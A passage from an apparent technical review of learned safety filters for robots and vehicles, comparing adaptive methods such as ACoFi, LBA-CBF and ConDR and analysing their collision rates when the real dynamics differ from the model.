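- A quadcopter flew through a narrow passage with a fan blowing across it. With the adaptive filter it got through in 9 of 10 trials, and with the non-adaptive one the wind pushed it into the wall every time. They suggest that uneven airflow caused the single adaptive failure.
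- A wheeled robot's path was suddenly blocked by a falling block. The adaptive filter backtracked and found another way, while the non-adaptive one led to a collision. The outcome was highly consistent over five trials.

These results show that the updates can be fast enough for a real robot, but the sensing was simulated and the robots were tracked with motion capture. For the wind test, disturbance bounds had been fitted to different fan speeds beforehand, so the quadcopter only had to detect the wind and apply one of them. This is easier than working out how strong an unknown wind might be.

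Computing speed can also limit how far ahead the repaired function accounts for obstacles. Each iteration in these tests covered 0.1 seconds of motion, and the computer completed two to five iterations per second. If a car takes two seconds to stop, h would need about 20 iterations to account for a new obstacle over the whole braking manoeuvre. At the same rate, those iterations would take 4 to 10 seconds, during which a car at 10 m/s travels 40 to 100 metres.

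### Adapting the threshold

Grid methods do not work for a filter that takes camera images as input. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) presents ACoFi, a method that keeps the learned value function fixed and adjusts the filter's threshold instead.

After each action, the filter observes the next state and compares the critic's prediction Q(s, a) with the training target y from the discounted safety Bellman equation.

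The error is max{0, Q(s, a) − y}, so it counts only predictions that were too optimistic. The filter sets an allowance q from its past errors and accepts a task action only if

Q(s, a) ≥ q + γε + (1 − γ) ℓ(s),

where ε is the value that the designer wants to maintain. A miss is a step whose error exceeds the allowance. Let ρ be the target rate of misses. The filter chooses q so that a fraction ρₜ of its past errors exceeds it, and then adjusts that fraction:

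ρₜ₊₁ = ρₜ + λ(ρ − mₜ),

where mₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. Misses lower ρₜ, which raises the allowance. If ρₜ falls close enough to zero, the allowance becomes infinite and the filter switches to the safety policy whatever the critic predicts.

This rule limits the average miss rate without any assumption about where the errors come from. With the settings in the paper's car experiment, ρ = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, and a start at ρ₁ = 0.2, the miss rate over T steps is at most

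0.2 + 17/T.

Over 1,000 steps this is 21.7%. For the first 21 steps the bound is above 100%, so it says nothing.

The miss rate does not bound the probability of a collision. Many misses are harmless, because the critic can be too optimistic about a state that is still safe. But a single miss can be fatal, and the bound allows all the misses to occur in a row. Suppose the critic is not too optimistic on any of the first 80 steps. By then ρₜ has risen from 0.2 to 1 and the allowance is zero. If the dynamics then change and every prediction is too high by the same amount, the allowance takes 20 misses to reach the size of the error. The total is then 20 misses in 100 steps, exactly the target rate. At 50 decisions a second, a car at 10 m/s travels 4 metres during those 20 steps.

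Q and y can also agree while both are wrong, as they did in Cao and Bansal's slippery zone. Huriot and colleagues call their guarantee soft and say that it doesn't certify the safety policy.

The ACoFi experiments likewise count steps on which the learned value fell below a threshold, not collisions. In a simulated car task with random changes to speed and steering, runs of about 600 steps averaged 3.4 such steps with a fixed threshold and 2.4 with ACoFi. With changes to steering alone, the averages were 4.8 and 1.7. In a harder task with movable obstacles, the average was 140 of 1,000 steps with a fixed threshold, 36 with ACoFi at ρ = 0.2, and 20 at ρ = 0.1. The car reached about 1.2 goals per run with either the fixed threshold or ACoFi at ρ = 0.2, compared with 5.9 without a filter.

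### Comparing predictions with observations

In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal use an error signal computed from the robot's observations. At each step, the world model predicts the next internal state. When the next image arrives, an encoder computes the internal state from it, and the prediction error is the distance between the two states.

The filter uses past errors to set the radius of a ball around its next predicted state, updating the radius by the same kind of rule that ACoFi uses for its allowance. It then searches the ball for the state with the lowest safety value and uses that value to decide whether to accept the action. The radius has an upper limit taken from a set of calibration runs, and the filter uses this limit at the start, when it has few measurements.

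The prediction error rose as soon as the car entered the slippery zone, and the ball grew, so this filter steered the car away in time, unlike ACoFi and the filter based on disagreement among networks.

For the arm that threw a tomato, this time from a dustpan, Cao and Bansal compared four filters over 480 runs. They replayed recorded throws, some of which had missed the bin, and counted how many of the misses each filter prevented:

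- Under the training conditions, every filter prevented a significant number.
- When the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the dustpan, ACoFi and a filter without adaptation prevented few. The new method and the disagreement-based filter prevented many.
- With delayed images, the best of the other filters prevented half as many as the new method.

In a simulated task where an arm carried a globe past a vase, the disagreement-based filter had the fewest failures of any method, including the new one, with a different time step or delayed images. But it often left the arm stuck, because it treated unfamiliar states as unsafe and then could not get the arm out of them.

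The paper proves a bound on how often the prediction error exceeds the radius. With the settings for the real arm, the bound is a fraction 0.45 + 17/T of the steps, at 75% confidence, where T is the number of steps in the run. For a ten-second run of 150 steps, the bound is 56%. It assumes that the new run resembles the calibration runs. Cao and Bansal state that the method is reactive and gives no formal safety guarantee.

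Another weakness is that the method corrects the predicted state but not V itself. For the car with weak brakes, V is 2.5 metres too high at 10 m/s, but correcting for one step's prediction error lowers it by only a few centimetres. The method can work only if the observed errors make the ball large enough to cover the error in V as well. This may be easier in a world model, where prediction errors can be large, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

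### Keeping several models

Averaging over all past data makes an estimate precise but slow to change. Suppose a car has measured its maximum deceleration 500 times, with an average of 5 m/s² and noise of 0.5 m/s² per measurement, and the true value then drops to 4 m/s². After 50 more measurements the average is still 4.91, and an interval of two standard errors runs from about 4.87 to 4.95. The true value is far outside this interval, so a guarantee that requires the interval to contain it no longer applies.

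AL-Sunni, Radu and colleagues (2026), in *LBA-CBF*, use only the most recent data. Their filter keeps a bank of candidate models, for example with thousands of combinations of wind, drag and payload. At each step, it works as follows:

1. Every model predicts the latest change of state.
2. The filter adds up each model's squared errors over the last W steps.
3. It keeps the model with the lowest total, plus every model whose total is within a tolerance η of the lowest.
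4. It finds the action closest to the proposed one that satisfies the barrier condition for all the models it has kept.

With η = 0 the filter uses only the best-fitting model, and with a very large η it guards against every model in the bank. A model that the data contradict drops out but can return later. AL-Sunni and colleagues contrast this with standard adaptive methods, which only narrow the set of possible parameters and so can't expand it when the dynamics change.

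They prove that the system stays safe if the following conditions hold at every step:

- The bank contains a model that is no more optimistic than the real system about how each action affects the barrier function.
- The tolerance is large enough to keep that model.
- Some allowed action satisfies the barrier condition for all the models kept.
- A change in the dynamics does not itself push the system outside the conditions that the barrier method needs.

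If the bank contains a suitable model, a large enough tolerance always exists, but the controller can't calculate how large it has to be, so designers choose it by experiment. The last condition is an assumption that excludes some of the most dangerous sudden changes. It holds automatically if the action affects the barrier function within one step, but a barrier function that is just the distance to an obstacle usually responds more slowly.

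In simulation, a quadrotor with an unknown payload flew through five gates while the wind reversed direction three times. The bank held 11,341 models, and the filter looked back over five steps, or 0.1 seconds. The researchers ran each method from the same 26 starting points:

| Filter | No collision | Reached the goal without collision |
|---|---|---|
| Told the true dynamics | 100% | 100% |
| LBA-CBF, all three tolerances | 100% | 100% |
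| Three other adaptive filters | 62% to 88% | 62% to 88% |
| Fixed worst-case bound | 100% | 0% |
| Fixed model, no adaptation | 46% | 0% |

With the fixed worst-case bound, the quadrotor avoided the obstacles only by flying out of the test area. Across the original course and some random variations, a larger tolerance kept the quadrotor further from obstacles. The median closest approach was 16.7 centimetres with η = 0 and 26.7 centimetres with the largest tolerance. In every collision observed under the other adaptive filters, the quadrotor was near an obstacle and no action satisfied the barrier condition, so the software fell back on the task controller's unfiltered command.

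AL-Sunni and colleagues also flew a real quadrotor past an obstacle with a fan blowing towards it. LBA-CBF kept the quadrotor out of the unsafe region in all eight runs, while a filter with a fixed model let it enter in six of eight. In another test, they cut the rope holding a swinging payload in mid-flight, and the quadrotor stayed safe.

The simulated conditions were good for the method because the bank covered winds up to 4.7 times as strong as the real one, and each wind lasted much longer than the look-back window. A longer window reduces the effect of noise but keeps outdated data for longer, while a window of one step makes the choice of model depend on a single noisy measurement.

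### When the measurement comes too late

All these methods use past errors to prepare for future ones, but they need different things to stay the same:

| Method | What links past measurements to future safety |
|---|---|
| Gaussian process | The disturbance varies smoothly between states |
| Parameter estimation | The true parameters stay in the estimated set |
| RefineCBF and HJ-Patch | The environment stays as measured until the update is finished |
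| ACoFi | Errors in the learned value rise when real danger does |
| Observed prediction error | New runs resemble the calibration runs, and the errors are large enough to cover the error in V |
| LBA-CBF | Each set of dynamics lasts longer than the look-back window |

The filter must also detect the mismatch while an escape still exists. Let V_old be the exact safety value function before a sudden change in the dynamics and V_new the one after it. Suppose the filter takes τ seconds to respond, and V_new can fall by at most L per second in the meantime. The system can still escape if V_new is above Lτ when the change happens. But before the change, the filter has kept only V_old above its threshold c. To be sure of an escape from every state, the designer therefore needs

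c ≥ Lτ + the largest value of V_old − V_new at any state.

Faster detection reduces Lτ. The other term depends on how much worse the dynamics can suddenly become. The designer cannot determine this from measurements made before the change, so they have to assume a limit on it, which is again a disturbance bound set in advance.

For the car at 10 m/s, the old filter allows coasting until the wall is 10 metres away. If the brakes suddenly become weaker and the car coasts until the filter responds, it can stop only if the change happens at least this far from the wall:

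| New braking limit | No delay | 0.1 s delay | 0.5 s delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 12.5 m | 13.5 m | 17.5 m |
| 3 m/s² | 16.7 m | 17.7 m | 21.7 m |
| 2 m/s² | 25 m | 26 m | 30 m |

Now suppose the road is dry until 20 metres from the wall and icy from there on. The brakes can slow the car at 5 m/s² on the dry road and 2 m/s² on the ice. When the car reaches the ice at 10 m/s, V_old is 10 metres, so the filter does not intervene. But the car now needs 25 metres to stop. Even if the filter detected the ice and braked instantly, the car would hit the wall at about 4.5 m/s.

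In practice the filter would do worse, because a coasting car gives no measurement of how well it can brake. The filter first brakes 10 metres from the wall, detects the ice only then, and the car hits the wall at about 7.7 m/s. The same problem occurs if the brakes wore out a month ago and nobody has braked hard since, because the filter has no error to learn from until it needs full braking. Testing the brakes early would reveal the wear if the test is hard enough to reach their limit, but a test on dry road doesn't show how well the car brakes on ice.

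Gradual changes are much easier to handle. If the brakes lose 0.1 m/s² of strength every second and the filter's estimate is half a second old, a car at 10 m/s needs about 10.2 metres to stop rather than 10 metres, allowing for the further loss during the stop. A threshold of 25 centimetres is enough at that speed.

Sensors that look ahead can help with sudden changes because they do not need an error to happen first. If a camera identifies the ice when the car is still 2 metres away, the car has a fifth of a second to brake at full strength on the dry road. It then reaches the ice at 8.9 m/s and stops just before the wall. If the car detected the ice only after reaching it, even instant detection would be too late. However, the filter still needs a limit, set in advance, on how slippery ice can be, just as the quadcopter in the wind test needed bounds that the researchers had fitted before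 the flight.

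## Collision rates when the dynamics match the model

To measure the harm done by wrong dynamics, we need the collision rate with correct dynamics as a baseline. If a filtered car collides in 8% of runs with worn brakes and in 7% with the brakes its designer modelled, the wear explains few of the collisions. Collisions with correct dynamics come from errors in the learned function, starting states from which a collision was unavoidable, or limitations of the filter.

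### Separating the causes

*Safe Reinforcement Learning of Robot Trajectories in the Presence of Moving Obstacles* (Kiemel, Righetti and colleagues, 2024) separated several of these causes in simulations of a robot arm. A task policy proposed a random movement ten times a second. The filter simulated each proposal followed by several steps of a learned evasive policy, and executed the proposal only if the simulation contained no collision. The filter's simulator used the same physics as the test. To rule out starts where a collision was already unavoidable, the tests began only in states from which the evasive policy could keep the arm safe for three seconds.

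A short horizon was enough to cause collisions. With two objects orbiting the arm on fixed paths, the average time to a collision was 6.8 seconds when the filter's horizon was 0.1 seconds, 170 seconds when it was 0.5 seconds, and more than 2,000 seconds when it was 2 seconds.

Random obstacle motion limits the benefit of a longer horizon. In another setting, a person's hand moved to randomly chosen points near the arm. With a two-second horizon, the average time to a collision was 72 seconds when the filter had to predict the hand's destination, and more than 2,000 seconds when it was given the destination.

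The fallback also affects how soon collisions happen, because a stopped arm can't move out of the way. When the arm braked to a stop instead of using the evasive policy, the average time to a collision was 14 seconds with the orbiting objects and 32 seconds with the hand.

The filter had to run a new simulation for every 0.1-second step, which took roughly 0.2 to 0.5 seconds with a two-second horizon. This is too slow for a real robot, so Kiemel and colleagues also trained networks to estimate the probability of a collision. The networks were fast enough for real time but added learning error. A policy trained to reach targets among the orbiting objects collided after 423 to 1,647 seconds on average, depending on the network's inputs and its threshold. The simulation-based filter did better, but it was tested with random movements, so the comparison is rough.

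The share of runs with a collision depends on the length of the runs as well as the average time to a collision. If collisions occur at a constant rate, averaging one every 100 seconds, about 10% of ten-second runs and 45% of one-minute runs contain at least one.

### Reading small counts

Many robot experiments consist of ten or twenty runs. If the true probability of a collision is p, then n independent runs all avoid one with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with zero collisions at 95% confidence:

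p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Runs, all without a collision | Highest collision rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 400 | 0.75% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

For more than about 30 runs, the limit is close to 3/n.

Comparisons between controllers need similar care. Suppose one controller succeeds in all ten of its runs and another succeeds in seven of ten. If the two were equally good, and three of the twenty runs failed, all three failures would be the second controller's about 11% of the time.

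Runs that use the same trained network share its errors, so they give little information about what another training run would produce. If five training runs all give a good network, up to 45% of future training runs could still give a bad one. For example, in the three-variable aircraft problem in *ConDR*, four of the five trained networks missed no unsafe states and the fifth missed about 0.45%, so the average of 0.09% doesn't match any of them.

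### Starts known to be safe

ConDR's theorems do not cover its trained networks, so the case for using them depends largely on tests. *ConDR* tested switching filters with a threshold of zero. In the aircraft problem, one aircraft flew straight ahead unless the filter overrode it, while an opponent tried to hit it. The opponent either turned towards the aircraft as sharply as possible or followed the gradient of a DeepReach network to approximate the most harmful choice. Every filter faced the same DeepReach opponent.

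The researchers ran each trained network from 400 starting states, using the same states for every method. They trained five networks per method for the three-variable version of the problem and three for each of the other systems.

In one set of tests, they used the exact solution to select starts that were truly safe. A filter with the exact V could have prevented every collision from these states over the horizon of the solution. The collisions below therefore reflect errors in the learned function or in how the filter used it:

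| Filter | 3 variables, pursuit | 3 variables, learned opponent | 6 variables, pursuit | 6 variables, learned opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8% | 21.5% | 14.0% | 16.0% |
| MADR | 9.0% | 17.2% | 4.8% | 11.3% |
| DeepReach | 4.6% | 4.0% | 3.4% | 9.8% |
| ConDR | 0.0% | 0.4% | 2.1% | 7.8% |

ConDR had no collisions in 2,000 runs. At 95% confidence, the collision rate is therefore at most about 0.15% averaged over the five networks, and at most 0.75% for any one of them.

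The filters overrode between 3.7% and 7.4% of steps, and within each column their override rates differed by at most half a percentage point. ConDR therefore did not achieve its lower collision rates by taking control more often.

The six-variable version is the same game as the three-variable one, but it describes each aircraft by its own position and heading instead of their relative position and heading. This doesn't make the game harder for the pilot, but the network has to learn a function of six variables instead of three. Against the learned opponent, ConDR's collision rate was 0.4% in the three-variable version and 7.8% in the six-variable one. The starting states and the opponent's network also differed, but the collision rate without the filter was lower with six variables, so harder starting states probably don't explain the increase.

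ConDR's accuracy on individual states would not have predicted this, since it missed a slightly smaller share of the unsafe states in the six-variable version. But that measure includes states the opponent would rarely steer towards, and does not test the gradient the filter uses to choose its evasive action.

An ablation in the three-variable game shows where ConDR's improvement over DeepReach came from. Building the condition V̂ ≤ ℓ into DeepReach's network reduced collisions from 4.6% to 1.9%. Adding ConDR's loss terms without a margin lowered the rate further to 1.3%, a drop small enough to be due to chance, and adding the margin of 0.02 eliminated the remaining collisions. With the loss terms and the margin but without the built-in condition, the collision rate was 9.0%, about twice DeepReach's.

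DeepReach and MADR also had no collisions in this game when their threshold was 0.03 or more, but they then intervened 60% to 80% more often than ConDR did with a threshold of zero.

### Starts that may already be lost

For larger systems, nobody can compute the exact solution, so the researchers chose starting states at a distance from the failure set without knowing whether they were safe. They did this for all four systems. The two larger ones had no opponent. In the nine-variable problem, three cars drove straight ahead and had to avoid one another. In the thirteen-variable problem, a quadrotor kept its initial velocity and orientation and had to avoid a cylinder.

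| System | No filter | DeepReach | ConDR | Steps overridden, DeepReach | Steps overridden, ConDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, 3 variables | 26.5% | 8.3% | 4.7% | 9.4% | 8.8% |
| Aircraft, 6 variables | 18.2% | 11.8% | 9.6% | 6.9% | 7.1% |
| Three cars, 9 variables | 15.5% | 12.6% | 4.2% | 5.2% | 5.2% |
| Quadrotor, 13 variables | 8.5% | 8.1% | 5.2% | 0.6% | 1.4% |

Some of these collisions were probably unavoidable. In the three-variable game, ConDR's networks had collisions in at most 0.4% of runs from verified starts but 4.7% from unverified ones. Most of the runs in that 4.7% therefore probably began in states from which no filter could have prevented a collision. For the cars and the quadrotor, the unavoidable share is unknown.

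The methods can still be compared fairly because they ran from the same starts. In the nine-variable problem, ConDR avoided a collision where DeepReach had one in at least 8.4% of all starts, so most of DeepReach's failures there were avoidable. With the quadrotor, DeepReach prevented about one in twenty of the collisions that occurred without a filter, and ConDR prevented about four in ten. The quadrotor is the only system where ConDR intervened much more often than DeepReach, though both intervened rarely.

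### Static obstacles

Barrier functions are harder to learn from recorded drives, because the designer can't choose which states to sample. In *Estimating Control Barriers from Offline Data*, Yu, Farrell and colleagues (2025) assumed that the vehicle's equations of motion were known but that most of the recorded states near danger had no label. They labeled states from collision-free drives as safe and collision states as unsafe. They left the nine states before each collision, which covered 1.8 seconds in the simulations, unlabeled because the vehicle could still have escaped from some of them.

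During training, the method labels such a state safe if a second network finds an action leading to a state that the barrier function rates as safe and that resembles the training data. Otherwise it labels the state unsafe.

The second network also fixes a problem with the usual training method, which requires every recorded action in a safe state to satisfy the barrier condition, even though only at least one available action needs to. If several drivers recorded the data, a careless action in a safe state can distort the whole function. Yu and colleagues apply the condition only to the safest action that the second network can find.

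The tests used three simulated vehicle models with five state variables each, and 100 random scenarios per setting. The usual method did worse when the data came from controllers with varied settings. The new method could use such data, and its full version learned fastest and most stably. The paper plots the success rates as learning curves but does not give the numbers.

*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) gives success rates for static obstacles. A network takes a map of the robot's surroundings and produces a barrier function. Like ConDR, the method subtracts a non-negative correction from the distance to the nearest obstacle, so the barrier function can never label a position inside a mapped obstacle as safe. A grid solver computed the training targets.

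A simulated quadrotor flew towards a goal among ten cylinders, using a controller that ignored obstacles, so only the filter could steer it away from them. Over 200 scenarios, the learned barrier succeeded in 91.5% and a hand-designed barrier in 58.5%. When the cylinders' radii varied between 0.2 and 1 metre, instead of the 0.5 metres used in training, the success rates were 90.5% and 45%. Some runs failed because the quadrotor ran out of time, so the collision rate with the learned barrier was at most 8.5% in the first test. Derajić lists approximation error, signal delays and the map's limited size and resolution as possible causes of the remaining failures.

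Derajić also tested a real delivery robot driving at constant speed through ten obstacle layouts. One planner succeeded in two layouts without the filter and in all ten with it. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, although the true failure rate with the filter could still be as high as 26%. The best unfiltered planner succeeded in seven layouts, so the filtered system's advantage over that planner is much less certain.

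A policy can also fail in ways that a collision count doesn't measure. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*, from June 2026, trained a policy to steer a car around an obstacle on a slippery road and back into its lane. It learned the safety value function from more than 300 real avoidance manoeuvres by five professional drivers. Adding mirrored and shifted copies brought the dataset to about 4.4 million transitions, with about 35% of the trajectories ending in a collision. The value function set the safety cost during training, and no filter checked the policy's actions at run time.

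In simulation, the obstacle was 40 metres ahead and the car had to reach a point 80 metres ahead. The paper compared three ways of training the policy, using ten random seeds:

| Safety cost based on | How training adjusted the weight on safety | No collision | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned value function | Feedback controller | 100% | 100% |
| Present margin only | Feedback controller | 100% | 70% |
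| Learned value function | Ordinary gradient steps | 100% | 90% |

The collision rates do not distinguish the methods, and with one run per seed, each is compatible with a true rate of up to 26%. The goal rates are more informative because a car that left the road or turned too far counted as a failure even if it missed the obstacle, but ten successes against seven is still weak evidence. The policies trained with the value function also had higher minimum safety values, but this measure favours them because it uses the same function that shaped their training.

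In a later test on a real car at about 15 m/s, with stability control switched off, the policy's peak sideways speed was 0.67 m/s, compared with 1.24 m/s for a conventional planner. This single comparison shows that the policy can work on a real car, but provides almost no evidence of how often it would fail.

### Crowds of moving obstacles

Derajić also tested a filter for moving pedestrians, and the results show how collision rates change with the number of obstacles. The designer first computes V for one robot and one pedestrian in relative coordinates, assuming the worst pedestrian motion within set limits, then trains a network to approximate it. The filter evaluates the network for each pedestrian in range and combines the results with a smooth minimum, so the same network works for any number of pedestrians.

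A simulated ground robot with a safety filter had to cross a crowd of pedestrians who did not avoid it, and it could not stop. Over 100 scenarios at each crowd size, it succeeded without a collision in about 95% of runs with 5 pedestrians, 92% with 10 and 82% with 15. The best conventional planner's success rate was about 5 percentage points lower with 5 pedestrians and was 64% with 15. A simulated quadrotor with a filter of the same design succeeded in every run with 5 pedestrians and in about 91% with 20. The success rates of two hand-designed barriers with 20 pedestrians were 76% and 79%.

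The combined function can be wrong even if V is exact for every pair. For example, a robot may be able to avoid one pedestrian only by turning left and another only by turning right. Each pairwise value is positive, so their minimum is also positive, even though the robot can't avoid both pedestrians. The error comes from how the filter combines the values, so better training of the pairwise network would not remove it.

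Derajić considers such traps a possible cause of the failures in dense crowds, but the success rates could be explained without them. If every five pedestrians independently added a 5% risk of failure, the ground robot would succeed in about 90% of runs with 10 pedestrians and 86% with 15, which is close to the measured rates given the number of runs. The robot also detected pedestrians only within 3.3 metres, and some turned more sharply than the filter assumed. Those sharper turns are a dynamics mismatch, so the crowd results are not a pure baseline for matched dynamics.

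Yu and colleagues faced a similar problem on a real wheeled robot. They trained the barrier function on 40 minutes of manual driving around pedestrians, about 25 of which came from drives that ended in failure. In 30 test runs per method, the robot succeeded 28 times with their method, 14 times with the usual barrier method, and 24, 24 and 26 times with three conventional controllers. Their method clearly did better than the usual barrier method, but its lead over the best conventional controller could be chance, since two equally good controllers would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about a third of the time. Both failures of the new method came from pedestrians who moved differently from those in the training data.

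### Failures during learning

Earlier work on learned safety critics often counted failures while the robot was still learning. In 2020, Thananjeyan and colleagues tested Recovery RL in this way on six simulated tasks. In four of them, the robot had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. They added up successes and failures from the start of online training, over ten training runs per method, and compared the ratio

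(successes + 1) / (failures + 1).

The Recovery RL paper reports that its method traded off successes against failures 2 to 20 times more efficiently than the next best method. In the two simplest navigation tasks, Recovery RL hardly ever hit an obstacle.

The Recovery RL experiments also used a da Vinci surgical robot, which had to bring the tip of its instrument within 2 millimetres of a target without touching printed obstacles. The policy and the critic received only images from an overhead camera. Over three training runs per method, Recovery RL was about three times as efficient as the next best method. It generally had more successes and fewer collisions than both a policy without constraints and one that weighed predicted risk against reward.

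These ratios can't be converted into collision rates for a trained robot. Suppose one method causes 20 collisions in its first 100 runs and none in the next 900, while another causes 20 spread evenly over 1,000 runs. If all other runs succeed, both methods have the same ratio, but by the end the first no longer causes collisions and the second still causes them in 2% of runs.

The count also leaves out the deliberate collisions used for pretraining. For the surgical robot, 649 of the 6,000 recorded transitions contained a violation.

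## Collision rates when the dynamics differ from the model

After measuring a baseline collision rate, a researcher can deliberately change the dynamics, leave the filter as it is and count the collisions again. Few studies have done this. The quadruped tests counted successful runs, and Huriot and colleagues counted steps with a low learned safety value, so neither gives a collision rate.

### A faster pursuer and a slower evader

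The most systematic test so far repeated *ConDR*'s two aircraft games with altered speeds. The pursuer flew faster than modelled by a fraction M and the evader slower by the same fraction, but the filter and the opponent's network still used the original speeds. The test covered five networks trained with a margin ε of 0.02 and three each for margins of 0, 0.05 and 0.10. As before, some of the starting states might already have been lost.

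For every margin, the collision rate stayed roughly level until M reached about ε and then rose. The networks with ε = 0 got worse almost as quickly as DeepReach. They have the same built-in condition and one-sided loss as the other ConDR networks, so the tolerance must come from the margin. But the overlap between the learned unsafe set and the exact one fell roughly in proportion to ε. At ε = 0.10, the exact solution can lose 0.1 of clearance, or 40% of the collision radius, over the one-second horizon.

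It is odd that M and ε should match at all. M is a pure fraction, while ε limits an error in the Hamiltonian, which has units of distance per second. To compare them, let v_p and v_e be the speeds of the pursuer and the evader, n_p and n_e unit vectors along their headings, and g the gradient of V with respect to the pursuer's position relative to the evader. The model predicts that this relative position changes at the rate v_p n_p − v_e n_e. The altered speeds add M(v_p n_p + v_e n_e), so the Hamiltonian changes by

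M(v_p n_p + v_e n_e)·g.

The change is largest when the pursuer chases the evader from directly behind. It is zero when the two fly head-on at equal speeds, because slowing one aircraft cancels the effect of speeding up the other.

The exact V also limits the size of g. If the pursuer starts one metre further to the left and makes the same turns, its whole path shifts by one metre, so the closest approach changes by at most one metre. The length of g is therefore at most 1, and the theorem covers every M up to

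ε/(v_p + v_e).

The predicted limit equals ε if the two speeds add up to one unit of distance per second. If they add up to 1.5, it is two thirds of ε. The paper does not report the speeds, so the predicted limit can't be compared exactly with the observed one. The match also depends on the choice of units. Halving the unit of distance would double ε and leave M unchanged, so collisions would start to rise when M reached about half of ε.

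The sweep is good evidence for the mechanism behind the theorem, since a larger margin delayed the rise in collisions in both games, but it is weaker evidence for the theorem itself. The theorem requires a residual of at most −ε at every state and time, which the trained networks don't achieve, and it doesn't cover what happens beyond the limit. Its guarantee of no collisions also applies only to states that the network labels safe, whereas the measured rates include starts from which no filter could have prevented a collision.

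Changing the speeds can add to those lost starts. Suppose a car at 10 m/s starts at a random distance between 10 and 60 metres from a wall. With brakes of 5 m/s² every start is safe. With brakes of 4 m/s², 5% of starts are lost, and the car would crash from them even with a filter designed for the weaker brakes. Lost starts may explain part of the rise in collisions at larger values of M, but they can't explain why the networks with small margins failed first, because the networks with ε = 0.10 kept the same collision rate at the same altered speeds.

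The sweep also does not show whether this tolerance requires ConDR's training. Over one second, the altered speeds can reduce clearance by at most M(v_p + v_e), and a higher threshold could cover that loss too. Raising DeepReach's threshold stopped its collisions from verified starts in the three-variable game, but the researchers tested this only at the original speeds.

### Errors in the filter's model and in the barrier

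Tayal and colleagues tested how much a poor dynamics model weakens a safety filter when the barrier function comes from real transitions. Their simulated vehicle moved at 0.6 units per second through a square two units wide, with an obstacle of radius 0.2 in the middle. The vehicle's tightest turn had a radius of 0.6, three times that of the obstacle, so it had to start turning early. Without the filter, the task policy, which imitated a log of random steering, stayed safe in 49% of episodes.

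All the filters used the same barrier function, and only the model that predicts the effect of an action differed. Tayal and colleagues made the model worse by cutting its training short, and ran 500 episodes with each version:

| Model in the filter | Mean prediction error | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| True dynamics | 0 | 0.5% |
| Learned model | 0.015 | 1.7% |
| Learned model, half the training | 0.029 | 3.0% |
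| Learned model, a quarter of the training | 0.045 | 3.7% |

Each additional 0.01 of prediction error made roughly another 0.7% of episodes unsafe. With 500 episodes, chance could explain the difference between neighbouring rows, but it is very unlikely to explain the difference between the first and last rows.

When Tayal and colleagues trained the barrier through the fully trained model, 5.4% of episodes were unsafe, about three times as many as when they used that model only in the filter. The reward also fell by 16%. This fits the earlier argument that an error in V does more damage than an error in the filter's one-step prediction. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of errors in V, because training through the model also introduces actions that are missing from the log, and Tayal and colleagues attribute the drop to those actions.

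They also added random noise to the steering to simulate model errors. With noise of up to 20% of the possible steering action, 97.9% of episodes stayed safe, compared with 98.3% without noise. This is limited evidence of robustness, because independent errors largely cancel. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 radians per second and changes every hundredth of a second, the heading is typically off by 0.02 radians after one second. A constant steering error of 0.2 radians per second would put it off by 0.2 radians, ten times as much. Worn brakes or a heavy load cause persistent errors like this. The safety rates of the three competing barrier methods in the same test also fell by no more than half a percentage point, so the noise was probably too mild to distinguish a robust filter from a fragile one.

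### Less grip than the filter assumes

In *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance*, Vamsi, Zinage and colleagues (2026) simulated a small racing car on a cluttered track 50 metres long and 4 metres wide. They reduced the friction of its tyres without updating the filter to account for the change.

An integral control barrier function treats the current control settings as part of the state, and the filter sets how fast they change, so it can respect limits on how quickly the steering can move. Vamsi and colleagues first learned the dynamics, then used the learned model to label states for the barrier. From each state they simulated 22 emergency manoeuvres, such as braking and swerving, for 1.5 seconds and kept the one with the most clearance. The assumed friction therefore affects both the barrier and the filter's predictions.

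With the correct friction and a speed of 4 m/s, the task planner alone was unsafe on 12 of 200 layouts, meaning that the car hit something or left the track. With the filter it was unsafe on none. The friction test used 16 layouts at the same speed:

| Friction, relative to the assumed value | Planner alone: unsafe | With filter: unsafe | Planner alone: reached the goal | With filter: reached the goal |
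|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 3 | 0 | 10 | 13 |
| 0.70 | 7 | 1 | 6 | 11 |

The filtered car failed less often than the planner alone at both friction levels, but the samples are small. At the lower friction, Vamsi and colleagues report p = 0.07 for the difference in safety. A paired test gives this value if the filtered car failed on a layout that the planner alone completed safely. If both had failed on that layout, p would be 0.03. At the higher friction, the planner alone failed three times and the filtered car never failed, which gives p = 0.25. At 95% confidence, the filtered car's true failure rate could be as high as 17% at the lower friction and 26% at the higher.

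The filter also had a built-in margin for error, because one of its constraints limits the car's predicted sideways acceleration to 80% of the assumed grip. A car that stays within this limit still has enough real grip at a friction of 0.85, but may not at 0.70, where the one failure occurred. When the filter can't meet all its barrier conditions, it can relax them at a penalty. It did this on 0.16% of steps with the correct friction, and on 1.4% and 1.0% of steps in the two tests.

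Vamsi and colleagues also report that the method breaks down at 6 m/s even when the dynamics match the model. The front tyres reach the limit of their grip, and the filter steers the car into the wall. The grip needed for a given bend grows with the square of the speed, so a car at 4 m/s would use the same share of its grip if friction fell to (4/6)², or about 0.44. This rough estimate suggests that the filter could fail badly with somewhat less friction than the test used, and ice has far less.

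A filter with a badly wrong model did much more harm. Vamsi and colleagues paired the same planner with a conventional filter, whose barrier came from a formula for a kinematic car, one that goes exactly where its wheels point. The simulated car's tyres slipped, though, and its steering and motor took time to respond. Even with the correct friction, the car was unsafe on 58 of 200 layouts at 3.5 m/s and 70 of 200 at 4 m/s, compared with 1 and 12 for the planner alone. Vamsi and colleagues attribute this to the wrong dynamics, but the two filters also differ in other ways, including in how the barrier was obtained.

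### Planar and realistic flight

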